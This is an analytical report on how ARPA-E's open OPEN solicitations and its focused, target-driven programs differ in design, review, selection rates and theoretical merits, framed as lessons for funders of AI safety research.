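# ARPA-E's open calls and focused programs compared, with lessons for funding AI safety research

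## How ARPA-E's open calls and focused programs work

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency within the US Department of Energy. It pays universities, companies and national laboratories to develop energy technologies that are too risky or immature for private investors, and it does no research itself. It asks for proposals in two main ways. In a focused program, a staff member picks one technical problem, sets numerical targets and invites teams to meet them. In an OPEN solicitation, held every three years, applicants may propose a transformative idea in any area of energy.

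Most funders rely mainly on either open calls or focused programs. ARPA-E has run both since its early days, with the same staff and nearly the same review procedure, so its record is useful for comparing their strengths. Funders of AI safety research face the same choice between an open request for proposals and a directed agenda.

### Origins, money and staff

*An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by the National Academies, is the fullest account of how the agency works. The National Academies advise the US government on science and had proposed the agency in a 2005 report, which may have made them more favorable to it. They wanted an energy counterpart to DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, with a very small staff that would turn over completely every three to four years. Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when it received $15 million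 through the ordinary budget and $400 million from that year's stimulus act.

The 2005 report had recommended $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion a year. Congress never came near $1 billion a year. Annual appropriations ran from $180 million in 2011 to $306 million in 2017. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* shows $460 million for each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, of which $420 million went to projects. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress for $200 million, a cut of 57 percent. In August 2026, Hiar (2026) reported in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* that the Academies had again strongly endorsed the agency, while the administration had sought to eliminate it or shrink it dramatically. Five days later, Bittle (2026) wrote in *US companies are on the cusp of big climate solutions* that President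 Trump seemed inclined to keep the agency.

ARPA-E has a small staff for the amount of money it handles. In 2016 it had about 54 people, 16 of them program directors, with contractors helping to manage the awards. The 2025 budget paid for the equivalent of 67 full-time staff.

Program directors matter most in this process. They are technical experts whom ARPA-E hires outside the normal civil-service rules for renewable three-year terms. They find research themes, design programs, recommend which projects to fund, supervise the work and recommend ending projects that miss their goals. The agency's director, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, makes the final selection. Congress made the program directors' terms short because it wanted people who would arrive with something difficult to do, do it, and make room for someone with other ideas.

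### From a director's idea to a focused program

The National Academies' 2017 assessment found that new focused programs arose almost solely from ideas that candidates for program director had pitched while applying for the job. When ARPA-E hires program directors, it is therefore also largely choosing research topics.

A new program director begins with what the agency calls a deep dive. The aim is to find *white space*, ARPA-E's term for a technical area that neither industry nor other public programs fund adequately. White space can be a gap in the funding pipeline, where a technology has reached a certain stage of maturity and nobody pays for the next one. It can also be a capability that ARPA-E considers a strategic need but that is just beyond what anyone can currently build.

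Program directors conduct the search mostly by reading the literature, visiting universities and companies, commissioning outside studies and publishing requests for information, in which they ask the field technical questions before offering any money. One of the first program directors spent six months canvassing people who work on power grids. Program directors also ask colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy whether anybody is already doing the work. One took "blank stares" and the reply "that will never work" as signs of being on the right track. These reactions seem a sound test of whether an area is empty, but a weaker test of whether it is worth entering, since people also give that reply when an idea really is unworkable.

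The program director next holds a workshop, where leading scientists, engineers and people from industry establish the state of the art and discuss which performance targets the field considers aggressive yet reachable. Some workshops don't lead to a program. If the program director wants to continue, all the other program directors attack and debate the proposal in a session that the agency calls "constructive confrontation". The program director then revises the plan and takes it to the agency's director. If the agency's director approves it, ARPA-E publishes the call.

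By then the question can be very narrow. In December 2014 ARPA-E announced MOSAIC, a solar program whose full name is Micro-scale Optimized Solar-cell Arrays with Integrated Concentration. The idea was to concentrate sunlight onto very small cells inside a thin array, and to convert 50 percent more of the sunlight into electricity than a conventional flat panel does. For places with strong direct sunlight, the call set these targets:

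| | Whole array turns to follow the sun | Tracking built into the array |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at the module's output | above 30% | above 30% |
| Production cost per square meter | below $125 | below $150 |
| Array height | below 2.5 cm | below 2.5 cm |
| Projected loss of performance | below 1% a year | below 1% a year |

A device had to meet all the targets at once. Full sun delivers roughly 1,000 watts per square meter, so a module at 30 percent efficiency produces 300 watts per square meter, and a ceiling of $125 per square meter comes to about 42 cents per watt. A team with an excellent but expensive cell would miss the cost target, as would a team with cheap but bulky optics miss the height target. ARPA-E set the performance and cost requirements and left applicants to work out how to build the device.

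The agency still works this way. The Department of Energy planned up to four new focused solicitations for fiscal 2026. In July 2026, ARPA-E set the deadline for full applications to *High-Performance Optimized Recycled Nuclear Isotopes for Gen IV Reactors (HORNIG)* (2026), a focused program on nuclear fuel.

### The OPEN solicitation

ARPA-E's first call, in May 2009, was open because the agency had no focused programs yet and was still hiring the people who would design them. The agency made its first awards that October.

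The early staff then decided to keep the open call as a supplement. They wanted most projects to belong to focused programs, each with a thesis about how a technology would change the energy system. They also wanted occasional open calls to find ideas they had not thought of themselves, and they hoped some of those ideas would inspire new programs. Jennifer Gerbi made the same case as acting director in an interview, which Bennet summarized in *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*. She said the open call lets the agency discover areas "that we had no idea existed".

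Another reason for open calls, which may matter as much, is that focused calls close. A good battery idea that turns up a year after the battery call has closed still needs a way to get funding, even though ARPA-E already knows about the topic. The National Academies report that ARPA-E's rationale for OPEN covers both work outside the topics of the focused programs and work that develops after those calls have closed.

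An OPEN call takes far fewer decisions to prepare than a focused program, because no program director has to defend a choice of problem to colleagues and no workshop has to agree on what a good result would be. ARPA-E published the call for its most recent round, *Vision OPEN 2024* (2024), on May 22, 2024, and gave applicants until July 16 to send a short first proposal. It planned to issue the instructions for full applications in November and to tell applicants the outcome in April 2025. The planned time from publication to selection was about eleven months, compared with five months from the first call to the first awards in 2009.

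ARPA-E has held OPEN rounds every three years since 2009, most recently in 2024, so the next is due in 2027. In 2015, the National Academies put the OPEN rounds' share of ARPA-E's funding at about one third, but the share depends a good deal on when it is measured. In their assessment's list of programs as of October 2016, the three OPEN rounds account for $459 million of about $1.62 billion, or 28 percent. Excluding the eight focused programs that came after OPEN 2015 raises the share to 33 percent.

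The share has probably fallen further since then. ARPA-E planned to award about $150 million in the 2024 OPEN round, or about 12 percent of three years of project funding at the 2024 and 2025 level of $420 million a year. The estimate is rough because the planned awards depended on appropriations, but the decline seems fairly clear because the budget has grown a lot since 2015 and the OPEN rounds have not.

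### The steps that both routes share

After the funding announcement is published, OPEN and focused proposals go through the same procedure. Applicants first submit a concept paper, which was five to seven pages long at the time of the 2017 assessment and at most four in the 2024 round. Outside experts score it. Half the score is for impact, meaning the potential to transform a field and disrupt existing technologies rather than improve them in small steps, as most research does. The other half is for scientific and technical merit, which includes whether the approach is feasible and the team can carry it out.

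A Merit Review Board inside the agency, usually chaired by the program director, then discusses the scores and agrees on a list. The agency's director decides which applicants to encourage to submit a full application and which to discourage, to save people from writing long applications that have little chance. Discouragement seems to be only advice, since ARPA-E's 2024 rules required a valid concept paper from anyone who sent a full application but did not list encouragement among the conditions.

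The full application is much more demanding. Applicants must disclose their other funding and explain why other funders will not support the project. Outside reviewers meet in person as a panel and score impact (30 percent), technical merit (30 percent), the team's qualifications and experience (30 percent) and the management plan (10 percent). A strong record therefore counts for considerably more than in the concept paper, where the team's capability is one of five points under technical merit.

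ARPA-E then sends the reviewers' comments to the applicants, who may reply, often in four pages or less. DARPA does not do this. Before anyone makes a decision, applicants can correct a reviewer who has misread the physics, which is presumably most useful for unusual ideas. The Merit Review Board makes recommendations after considering the scores, the replies and the agency's policy priorities, and the agency's director selects the winners.

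No one has to follow the scores at any stage. Franklin Orr, then an under secretary of energy, defended this freedom by saying that "normal peer review kills many promising ideas". Program directors gave a more specific reason in 2012 to auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The directors said they liked to fund several technologies with different levels of risk to address the same challenge, because this made it more likely that at least one would work. Funding strictly in order of score could easily produce a set of similar, low-risk projects.

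After ARPA-E selects a project, the program director and the team spend about 90 days negotiating a budget, a work plan and a series of milestones, including go/no-go points at which the agency can stop the project. Teams tend to propose milestones they know they can reach, and the agency pushes for harder ones. The average award in 2017 was $2.7 million, and the standard project for developing a technology lasted 36 months. ARPA-E sets aside the whole sum at the start so that a later budget cut by Congress does not end a project that is going well. By May 2015, the agency had terminated 21 projects early for missing milestones. Since 2019, a separate series of calls named SCALEUP has offered further money to technologies that ARPA-E funded before, whether through an open call or a focused program.

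### Where the routes differ

The most obvious difference is that the program director picks the problem in a focused program, while the applicant picks it in an OPEN solicitation. The director chooses after months of preparation and an argument with every other program director. This changes what reviewers have to judge. Reviewers of MOSAIC proposals could concentrate on whether a particular design would produce thin, efficient, cheap solar arrays, because ARPA-E had already decided that such arrays were worth having. An OPEN applicant has four pages to argue both that the problem matters and that the solution might work, and reviewers have to weigh both claims at once.

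Comparing proposals is also much easier in a focused program. The National Academies describe both kinds of call as having technical categories and performance targets, but the two use categories differently. In MOSAIC, each category set the targets a design had to reach, so a reviewer could compare any two designs in the same category on efficiency, cost, height and durability. In the 2024 OPEN round, ARPA-E used categories only to find reviewers with the right expertise, and told applicants that the category would not affect how merit was judged. Those categories covered most of energy technology, from grid-scale batteries to human-powered vehicles.

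Reviewers can still assess how far each OPEN proposal goes beyond the state of the art in its own field. But they have no common unit for comparing a better transformer with a better fuel cell, and transformer experts may simply score more harshly than fuel cell experts. The Merit Review Board and the agency's director have to make that comparison. The freedom to depart from the scores is useful in a focused program and probably necessary in an OPEN round. Program directors also tend to back several approaches to one challenge, which is harder to do when each proposal brings its own challenge.

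The remaining difference is in how ARPA-E manages the projects it funds. In a focused program, the person who wrote the call usually chairs the board that reviews the proposals, and then manages the projects. ARPA-E brings all the teams together for a kickoff meeting and again every year, so that each team hears what the others working on the same problem have found. OPEN projects get the same close supervision, with quarterly milestones, go/no-go points and a program director who can redirect the technical work. But the National Academies describe the kickoff and annual meetings as part of focused programs, and an OPEN winner has no group of teams working toward the same targets. Its program director also did not spend half a year studying that particular problem before ARPA-E funded the project.

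That last point is easy to overstate, because many focused projects must also end up with a manager who did not choose the problem. A program director's term and a typical project both last three years, so a director who spends the first year designing a program and choosing the teams will leave before the projects finish, unless ARPA-E renews the appointment.

### Forms in between

Several of ARPA-E's calls do not fit either description neatly, and the 2024 OPEN round is the most important of them. In Vision OPEN 2024, the agency described the energy system that it wanted to see by 2050 and asked for ideas that would help bring it about. The vision had three goals:

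- abundant primary energy without greenhouse gas emissions;
- an "intermodal energy superhighway", a network to move energy around the country as electricity, as chemicals or as heat;
- carbon as a sustainable raw material for plastics and other products.

Under these goals the agency listed eight topics and 18 subtopics, and each submission had to address exactly one subtopic. Some subtopics were nearly as open as the old calls, including one on fundamentally new, unexplored forms of primary energy. Others were narrow enough to resemble small focused programs, such as the one on modifying the polymers that plants and algae already make.

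The vision's numbers, unlike MOSAIC's, described what the world would need. ARPA-E wrote of increasing emission-free primary energy about tenfold, to 300,000 terawatt-hours a year, and of a grid that distributes some 13 terawatts. These figures did not specify how efficient a device must be or what it may cost, so applicants still chose their own technical targets, and reviewers had no more of a common standard than before.

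The scope did shrink, however. Under the first goal, ARPA-E refused to consider energy sources that directly emit greenhouse gases, even with carbon capture. It also excluded efficiency improvements, although energy efficiency is one of the purposes Congress wrote into the agency's founding law. An inventor with a better way to insulate windows would have struggled to find a subtopic in 2024, whereas earlier rounds invited proposals across all energy applications. For comparison, it is better to treat 2024 as a partly directed round, although the Department of Energy counts it as an OPEN round like the others.

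The calls that stay open all year are much smaller. ARPA-E's *Spurring Projects to Advance Energy Research and Knowledge Swiftly (SPARKS)* (2023) offered up to $500,000 per project for as long as 18 months, with about $10 million a year for new awards, enough for 20 projects at the maximum size. Applicants may send a four-page concept paper at any time. They choose the problem, as long as no current focused call covers it, and ARPA-E is most interested in concepts that could cut US energy use, energy imports or greenhouse gas emissions by whole percentage points. In the same document, the agency calls focused programs its "primary mechanism" and presents SPARKS as a complement to them. A SPARKS award can pay for a first test of a new technology, or for an analysis that helps the staff decide whether to build a focused program.

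SPARKS differs from an OPEN round in its application process and award terms as well as its size. ARPA-E strongly encourages applicants to talk to a program director before they submit anything. Once they submit, all contact has to go through a contracting officer. The idea is still the applicant's, but a program director can shape it, or talk the applicant out of it, before there is a proposal to review. Only applicants the agency invites may submit a full application. The awards are ordinary grants with lighter supervision than the cooperative agreements ARPA-E uses for larger projects, and universities, nonprofits and small businesses do not have to contribute any of the cost.

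ARPA-E's *Exploratory Topics* (2022) returns the choice of subject to the agency. It is also a standing call, but applicants respond to specific topics that ARPA-E adds over time. *Insight Issue 2* (2022), a magazine from the cable manufacturer Prysmian, describes the purpose as informing potential new program areas. An exploratory topic in effect lets staff see what a field has to offer before the agency commits to a full program. ARPA-E's *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* is broad in technical scope, but only researchers early in their careers may apply.

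The newest form is FASTER. Patel (2026), in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, reported on December 2, 2026 that the agency was testing it as a new approach to exploratory research. ARPA-E wants to make funding decisions faster, develop scientific talent and find technological opportunities beyond its established programs. The early staff gave much the same reason for keeping the open call, so FASTER is new mainly in its speed. An applicant who has an idea just after an OPEN deadline waits almost three years for the next round and then, on the 2024 timetable, most of another year for an answer.

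## When an open call or a set agenda should find better research, in theory

ARPA-E's early staff kept the OPEN solicitation because they expected outsiders to have good ideas that the agency had missed. This argument about information is the main theoretical case for any open request for proposals. The three arguments for a directed agenda are that some projects are worth more together, that shared targets make proposals easier to compare, and that some fields hardly exist until a funder builds them. The theory is fragmentary, and Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) point out in *Designing Scientific Grants* that economists have studied grants much less than patents and prizes.

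### What applicants know and the funder does not

A chemist knows things about her own work that a program director usually doesn't, such as which result looked odd last month. According to Carnehl and colleagues, a funder that lets researchers propose topics can more easily use what those researchers know about a project's prospects, but runs a higher risk of getting proposals that don't fit its interests. They also cite a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, in which it is efficient to let scientists choose their own questions in the early stages of research, when nobody can tell what a discovery will be worth commercially, even though some will stray from the intended line of research.

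But focused programs also collect applicants' knowledge, through visits, workshops and requests for information before setting targets. The information argument therefore holds only if applicants know something that these don't reveal. That seems plausible for ideas that fall between fields and for ideas that researchers keep to themselves. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) warn in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that program design depends heavily on researchers' willingness to share ongoing and perhaps confidential work. A researcher at a workshop with competitors has good reason to save an idea for a proposal.

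Applicants must also want to propose the valuable problems they know about, and economists have given two reasons to doubt that they will. In a model by Carnehl and Schneider, every answered question makes it easier to guess the answers to similar ones. Research close to known answers is easier, and researchers don't take full account of how much a new answer would help others, so they choose questions that are too familiar. Grants open to any topic lower the cost of research and encourage somewhat bolder questions, but in the model they can't get anyone to attempt "moonshots", the extremely novel questions that would guide later work. A funder may need prizes or mission-oriented grants for those.

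The other reason is crowding. In a model of corporate research, Hopenhayn and Squintani show that too many firms enter popular areas because no one can own an unsolved problem. Carnehl and colleagues suggest the same may be true of academics, and that a funder could use large grants to draw some of them elsewhere if it knows what they would otherwise work on.

### Projects that are worth more together

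Reviewers usually score one proposal at a time, which is fine if a project's value doesn't depend on what else the funder supports. Suppose a new solar array is useful only if it has a better cell, better optics and a better tracking mechanism, and three teams each propose one part. An open call that funds one proposal in ten, and decides on each independently, would fund all three about one time in a thousand. A program director who wants the array built would fund a proposal for each part.

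Concentrating money on rival solutions to one problem can produce less than spreading it across several problems. Suppose each approach has a 20 percent chance of working, whatever happens to the others. Five teams working on the same problem have a 67 percent chance of solving it, while five teams working on different problems will solve one on average. If all the problems are equally valuable and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing, spreading the money is better. Concentrating it is better only if the chosen problem is worth about one and a half times as much as each of the others, or if the teams learn enough from each other to raise everyone's chances.

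Shared targets may also help people the funder never pays. In 2010 ARPA-E created GRIDS, a program on storing electricity for the grid, and required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues report that this figure became the industry's benchmark, although their only example is an article about one battery company.

Directed agendas may also have an advantage where hardly anyone works on a problem, because an open call can only choose among the people who apply. The workshops before a program and the regular meetings during it can build a community around a goal, and Azoulay and colleagues argue that this community may matter for longer than any single project. They cite Colatat, who found that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies. That fits the argument, although DARPA may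 also prefer to fund people who collaborate widely. But researchers don't move very far from their previous work to get funding, so building a field may be expensive.

### Where the ARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues ask when a funder should copy DARPA and ARPA-E at all. All four worked on the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E, two as committee members and two as consultants, so they know the agency well but aren't entirely detached from it. They set three conditions:

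- **A mission with measurable goals.** A funder must be able to track progress toward the goals. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, a US program to revolutionize the understanding of the human brain, would suit the model, because no one can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.
- **A young technology.** As researchers put more effort into a technology, its performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve: slow progress, then fast, then slow again. The ARPA model suits the start of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have explored it. Research with no practical aim comes too early for the model, and polishing an established product comes too late.
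- **An inefficient innovation system.** Good ideas must be getting stuck on the way to market. A new energy device often needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers from its first day on sale. In pharmaceuticals, by contrast, start-ups take drugs through early trials and larger companies then buy them.

Of the three conditions, having measurable goals matters most for choosing between the two kinds of call. A funder that can't say what success would look like can't write good targets, but it can still run an open call. The other two conditions apply to ARPA-E's OPEN projects as much as to its focused ones.

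Azoulay and colleagues' account of the ARPA model also implies that OPEN projects should do somewhat worse than focused ones, even with the same staff and supervision. They describe the model as four practices: a flexible organization, programs that staff design themselves, freedom to choose projects, and close management afterward. They propose that each practice makes the others more effective, so a funder that adopts only some of them will get less from each. An OPEN round drops program design and keeps the rest. It resembles venture capital, which they describe as a system where outsiders bring the ideas and the funder is closely involved in carrying them out. They acknowledge that nobody had yet explored how these practices interact in research programs.

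### Choosing from a large pool or judging a small one well

An open call may draw very many proposals, so the funder can be selective. A focused program may draw fewer, but reviewers can compare them against the same targets. The following calculation is illustrative, and its selection rates are not ARPA-E's.

Suppose the true quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers' scores follow the same kind of curve. The correlation between scores and true quality, *r*, measures the reviewers' accuracy: at 0 the scores are pure noise, and at 1 they are perfect. If the funder takes the top fraction *p* of scores, the average score among the winners is the selection intensity,

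*i* = φ(*z*) / *p*,

where *z* is the cut-off score and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at that point. Scores only partly reflect quality, so the winners' true quality is on average lower than their scores:

expected quality = *r* × *i*.

An open call that takes the top 1 percent has an intensity of 2.67. With an accuracy of 0.3, its winners are on average 0.80 standard deviations better than a typical proposal. A focused call that takes the top 10 percent has an intensity of 1.755, but with an accuracy of 0.5, its winners are on average 0.88 standard deviations better. The open call does better if the focused call's accuracy is below about 0.46, which is 0.80 divided by 1.755.

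Being more selective helps surprisingly little. Funding the top 1 percent of proposals instead of the top 10 percent takes ten times as many proposals per award but raises the selection intensity by only 52 percent. Raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 improves the result by 67 percent.

All this assumes that the two pools are equally good. If they aren't, the formula becomes

expected quality = pool's average + *r* × *i* × pool's spread,

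where the spread is the standard deviation of true quality. Small differences are enough to change the answer:

| | Open call, top 1%, accuracy 0.3 | Focused call, top 10%, accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pools | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Open pool's average is 0.2 higher | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Focused pool's average is 0.2 higher | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Open pool's spread is 20% wider | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The open call does better if its pool's average is just 0.08 higher or its spread is about 10 percent wider. The last row probably understates the effect of spread, because large differences are easier for reviewers to see. If the reviewers' errors stay the same size, a 20 percent wider spread also raises their accuracy from 0.30 to 0.35, and the open call's winners then average 1.13.

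An open call may well attract both more brilliant proposals and more hopeless ones. That should matter to a funder looking for breakthroughs, since one great success can make up for many failures. The calculation assumes a bell curve, which has few extreme values. If a few projects are worth far more than the rest, a large pool is worth more than calculated, provided that reviewers can recognize the exceptional proposals.

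The accuracy of the final decision is what matters at ARPA-E. Azoulay and colleagues report that about half of the projects the agency selected from 2009 to 2015 would not have been funded if it had chosen strictly by average review score. Program directors' judgment could therefore correct for noisy scores in an OPEN round or add new errors.

### Who applies, and what it costs them

The accuracy of a funder's review also affects who applies. Carnehl and colleagues explain this with a model by Adda and Ottaviani, in which researchers know how good their projects are and apply only if their chance of winning justifies the effort. Noisier review brings a weak project's chances closer to a strong one's, so more researchers with weak projects apply and the average quality of proposals falls. If shared targets do make review more accurate, a focused program both attracts better proposals and chooses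 better among them. Published targets may also discourage weak applicants directly, since a team that can't meet the cost limit in MOSAIC, ARPA-E's solar program, knows not to apply.

Noisy review can also move money between fields in an open call. If a funder divides its budget according to demand, the fields with the noisiest review attract more applications and therefore more money. The European Research Council changed its budget formula in 2014 so that demand in one domain could affect the budgets of others. Adda and Ottaviani found that panels in fields where reviewers agree less gained money on average. A funder can avoid this by using its own judgment to divide the money, as ARPA-E does.

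Applying takes research time from strong applicants too. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) model scientists who decide how much work to put into a proposal, and count the research they could have done instead as waste. In their main example, as the funder accepts a smaller share of proposals, the average winner gets better but the waste grows faster. In the extreme case, with perfect reviewers and a single award for a great many applicants, the waste equals the value of the winning project. They didn't base their numbers on data, but they show that efficiency must eventually fall as awards become very scarce.

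Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers reported spending an average of 116 hours on one application. At that rate, applicants to the imaginary open call would spend a combined 11,600 hours for each award, or nearly six working years, and applicants to the focused call would spend 1,160 hours.

ARPA-E's short concept papers should reduce this burden, but similar changes at two other funders had discouraging results. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a two-stage process in 2012, partly to save applicants work. Gross and Bergstrom report that the total workload didn't fall meaningfully and that the foundation later dropped the process. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, researchers spent more time on them. Both cases fit the model, in which applicants' effort depends on the value and number of awards,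 not on the length of the form.

Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, doubts that so much of this time is wasted. Using a survey of US professors, he found that, at a given level of expected funding, those who planned to spend more time raising money did not plan to spend significantly less time on research. In an earlier survey, scientists said that about 38 percent of their proposal-writing time contributed directly to their scholarship. If the benefit to society of the work in a proposal outweighs the burden on the applicant, more competition can make a grant program more productive. The evidence is fairly weak, since only 3.3 percent of the invited professors completed the survey of professors and their answers were forecasts, but it is a good reason not to count every rejected proposal as a loss.

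The effort wasted on rejected proposals also depends on whether applicants can use them elsewhere. Someone who answers an open call has developed their own idea and can take it to another funder, while a design that meets one program's limits on cost and thickness may interest nobody else. Open calls could therefore produce many more rejections but waste less work on each one.

### Wrong problems and scattered money

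The main objection to a directed agenda is that the person who sets it may choose the wrong problem. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, a program gives $30 million to ten teams. If the problem turns out not to matter, all ten projects lose most of their value, however well the reviewers chose among them. This is part of what they call the "dark side of discretion." The more freedom program directors have, the more the results depend on their talent. Program directors may not suffer for a bad choice, because they leave after a few years and may find a good job anyway. ARPA-E spreads the risk across all its program directors, who typically create one program each, but a small funder with a single agenda can't spread it this way.

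An open call is much less likely to fail all at once, but it may scatter its money. Ten good projects in ten fields can leave every problem half solved, with no team able to use another's results. An open call may also attract too many ideas that the funder can't use. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of call at the US Air Force in *Opening up Military Innovation*, and they mention this danger in their Microeconomic Insights summary, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. They think open calls may particularly suit modular technologies with low barriers to entry. That fits the argument about complementary projects, since a funder loses little by supporting parts separately if each part is useful by itself.

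### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants know of good problems that the funder has missed | OPEN projects lead to new focused programs, or succeed in areas the agency had ignored | OPEN winners mostly work on topics the agency already knew about |
| Projects are worth more together | Teams in a program use each other's results and do better than similar teams outside it | Similar projects do equally well alone |
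| Shared targets improve selection | Selection decisions predict success better in focused programs | Decisions predict success equally well in both |
| A directed agenda builds a field | Newcomers join and stay after the money ends | Existing researchers relabel their work, then leave |

Comparing average results can't settle these questions, because the two kinds of call attract different applicants. It is more informative to compare narrow winners with narrow losers in each kind of call, or to follow applicants who entered both. Howell and colleagues could do this because the Air Force ran open and conventional competitions at the same time.

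It is harder to test how accurately a funder selects projects. A funder mostly learns how the projects it chose turned out, and those usually have similar, high review scores. This makes reviewers look less accurate than they are, especially when the funder follows the scores closely and rejects nearly everyone. Counts of patents and papers credit each project separately, so they can miss the value of projects that only work in combination. Supporting such combinations is one of the main reasons to run a focused program.

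## Who applies and how many are selected

ARPA-E's real selection rates are fairly close to those in the last section's calculation, which compared an open call that funds 1 percent of proposals with a focused call that funds 10 percent. According to the National Academies, by the end of 2015 the agency had selected about 2 percent of the concept papers submitted to OPEN rounds and about 11 percent of those submitted to focused programs. Those averages leave out the first OPEN round, where the rate was 1 percent.

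OPEN winners beat many more competitors than focused-program winners did, mostly because OPEN rounds had less money for each applicant. The difference does not necessarily mean that OPEN winners were better.

### The OPEN rounds

ARPA-E's first call, published in 2009, drew more than 3,700 concept papers. ARPA-E's *First Open Solicitation* (2012), a short summary of the round, reports that 500 scientists and engineers reviewed them in six months. Applicants then sent 334 full applications, and the agency chose 37 projects. That is 1 percent of the concept papers and 11 percent of the full applications, so quoting only one rate can make the round sound harsh or ordinary.

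Counts of winners are easier to find than counts of applicants, and no application counts for 2021 or 2024 seem to be public. WorkBoat, a marine trade publication, reported 68 projects and $175 million for OPEN 2021, and 225 projects and over $600 million for the four earlier rounds together. The University of Akron's *Faculty members awarded nearly $5.5 million for projects that advance energy technology* (2025) reports 49 projects and $147 million for the 2024 round.

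| OPEN round | Concept papers | Full applications | Projects | Total awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 3,700 | 334 | 37 | $158 million | $4.3 million |
| 2012, 2015 and 2018 combined | about 9,400 (partly estimated) | no count | 188 | over $440 million | about $2.4 million |
| 2021 | no count | no count | 68 | $175 million | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | no count | no count | 49 | $147 million | $3.0 million |
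| All six | no count | no count | 342 | over $920 million | about $2.7 million |

The second row gives the four-round totals minus 2009, which leaves 2012, 2015 and 2018. It includes more than 2,600 concept papers from 2018 and an estimated 6,800 from 2012 and 2015 combined (derived in the next part). On those numbers, ARPA-E selected about 2 percent of the concept papers in those three rounds.

The first round looks twice as selective as the later ones only because its awards were larger. If ARPA-E had made awards of $2.4 million in 2009, the same money would have paid for about 67 projects, or 1.8 percent of the concept papers.

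OPEN rounds account for about a fifth of the projects ARPA-E has funded and 22 percent of the money, based on the Association of American Universities' totals of more than 1,700 projects and $4.21 billion (AAU, 2026). The rest includes SCALEUP awards and small exploratory grants as well as focused programs.

ARPA-E chose the 2024 winners early. It had told applicants to expect an answer in April 2025, but Fusion Energy Base, a website that tracks the fusion industry, dates the awards to January 15, five days before the change of administration, which may well explain the timing. At least some of the money has since reached the researchers, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL researchers take on new energy challenges with ARPA-E funding* describes projects that are using it. In October 2025 the Department of Energy terminated 321 awards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOE Grant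 Termination Shutdown Show Down* (2025) lists ARPA-E among the six offices that had issued them, so some of the 49 projects could have lost their funding.

### The focused programs

Two consultants, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, assembled ARPA-E's internal records through 2015 for the National Academies' 2017 assessment. ARPA-E selected 5 percent of the 10,227 concept papers and 24 percent of the 2,335 full applications in these records. The concept papers from OPEN 2009 are missing, so the 2 percent selection rate for OPEN must come from the 2012 and 2015 rounds.

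The Academies did not publish the number of concept papers for each route, but it can be estimated from the rates. If the rate was 2 percent for OPEN, 11 percent for the focused programs and 5 percent overall, then OPEN received about two-thirds of the concept papers, or about 6,800, and the focused programs received about 3,400. Because all three rates are rounded, OPEN's true share could be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent. Even 55 percent is well above the two OPEN calls' share of the money ARPA-E committed after its first round and up to OPEN 2015, which was only about a quarter.

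The two consultants later published their own analysis of full applications. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, count 1,216 full applications to focused programs, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. Subtracting these from the Academies' totals leaves 1,119 full applications with a selection rate of about 16 percent. Most of the remainder probably came from OPEN rounds, though it also includes a few unusual focused calls that Goldstein and Kearney left out. With this approximation, it is possible to see where each route turns applicants away:

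| | Concept papers that led to a full application | Full applications selected | Concept papers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN 2009 | 9% | 11% | 1% |
| OPEN 2012 and 2015 | about 12% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Focused programs to 2015 | about 35% | 31% | about 11% |

By these estimates, about 20 percent of all concept papers after 2009 led to a full application. The Academies report that ARPA-E encouraged 19 percent of applicants to submit a full application, so the estimates are probably roughly right.

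The routes differ more at the first stage than at the second. Applicants to focused programs were about three times as likely as OPEN applicants to get past the concept paper, and among those who did, about twice as likely to win. In an OPEN round, nearly nine out of ten applicants got no further than the concept paper, which is only a few pages long. If ARPA-E misses brilliant outsiders in its open calls, it probably misses most of them at this stage. Almost nobody has studied it, because the detailed review scores that researchers have analyzed are for full applications.

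Selection rates also varied widely among focused programs. Some selected about 30 percent of their concept papers, nearly three times the average. Across all programs, including the OPEN rounds, the selection rate for full applications ranged from 10 to 70 percent. BEEST was a focused program on batteries for electric cars. Its 2010 call was for battery systems costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E selected nine of 74 full applications, or 12 percent, almost the same rate as in OPEN 2009. A focused call on a popular topic can be as competitive as an open one, at least in the second stage.

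All these figures for focused programs stop in 2015. ARPA-E doesn't seem to have published a comparable breakdown since, so it is hard to say whether the gap between focused programs and open calls has changed.

### What a selection rate can and cannot show

A selection rate depends on three quantities:

selection rate = budget / (average award × number of proposals).

The formula for the selection rate doesn't include proposal quality. Congress could double OPEN's rate by doubling its budget, even if the proposals stayed the same. Applicants can use the rate to estimate their odds, and funders can use it to estimate how much unpaid work a call creates.

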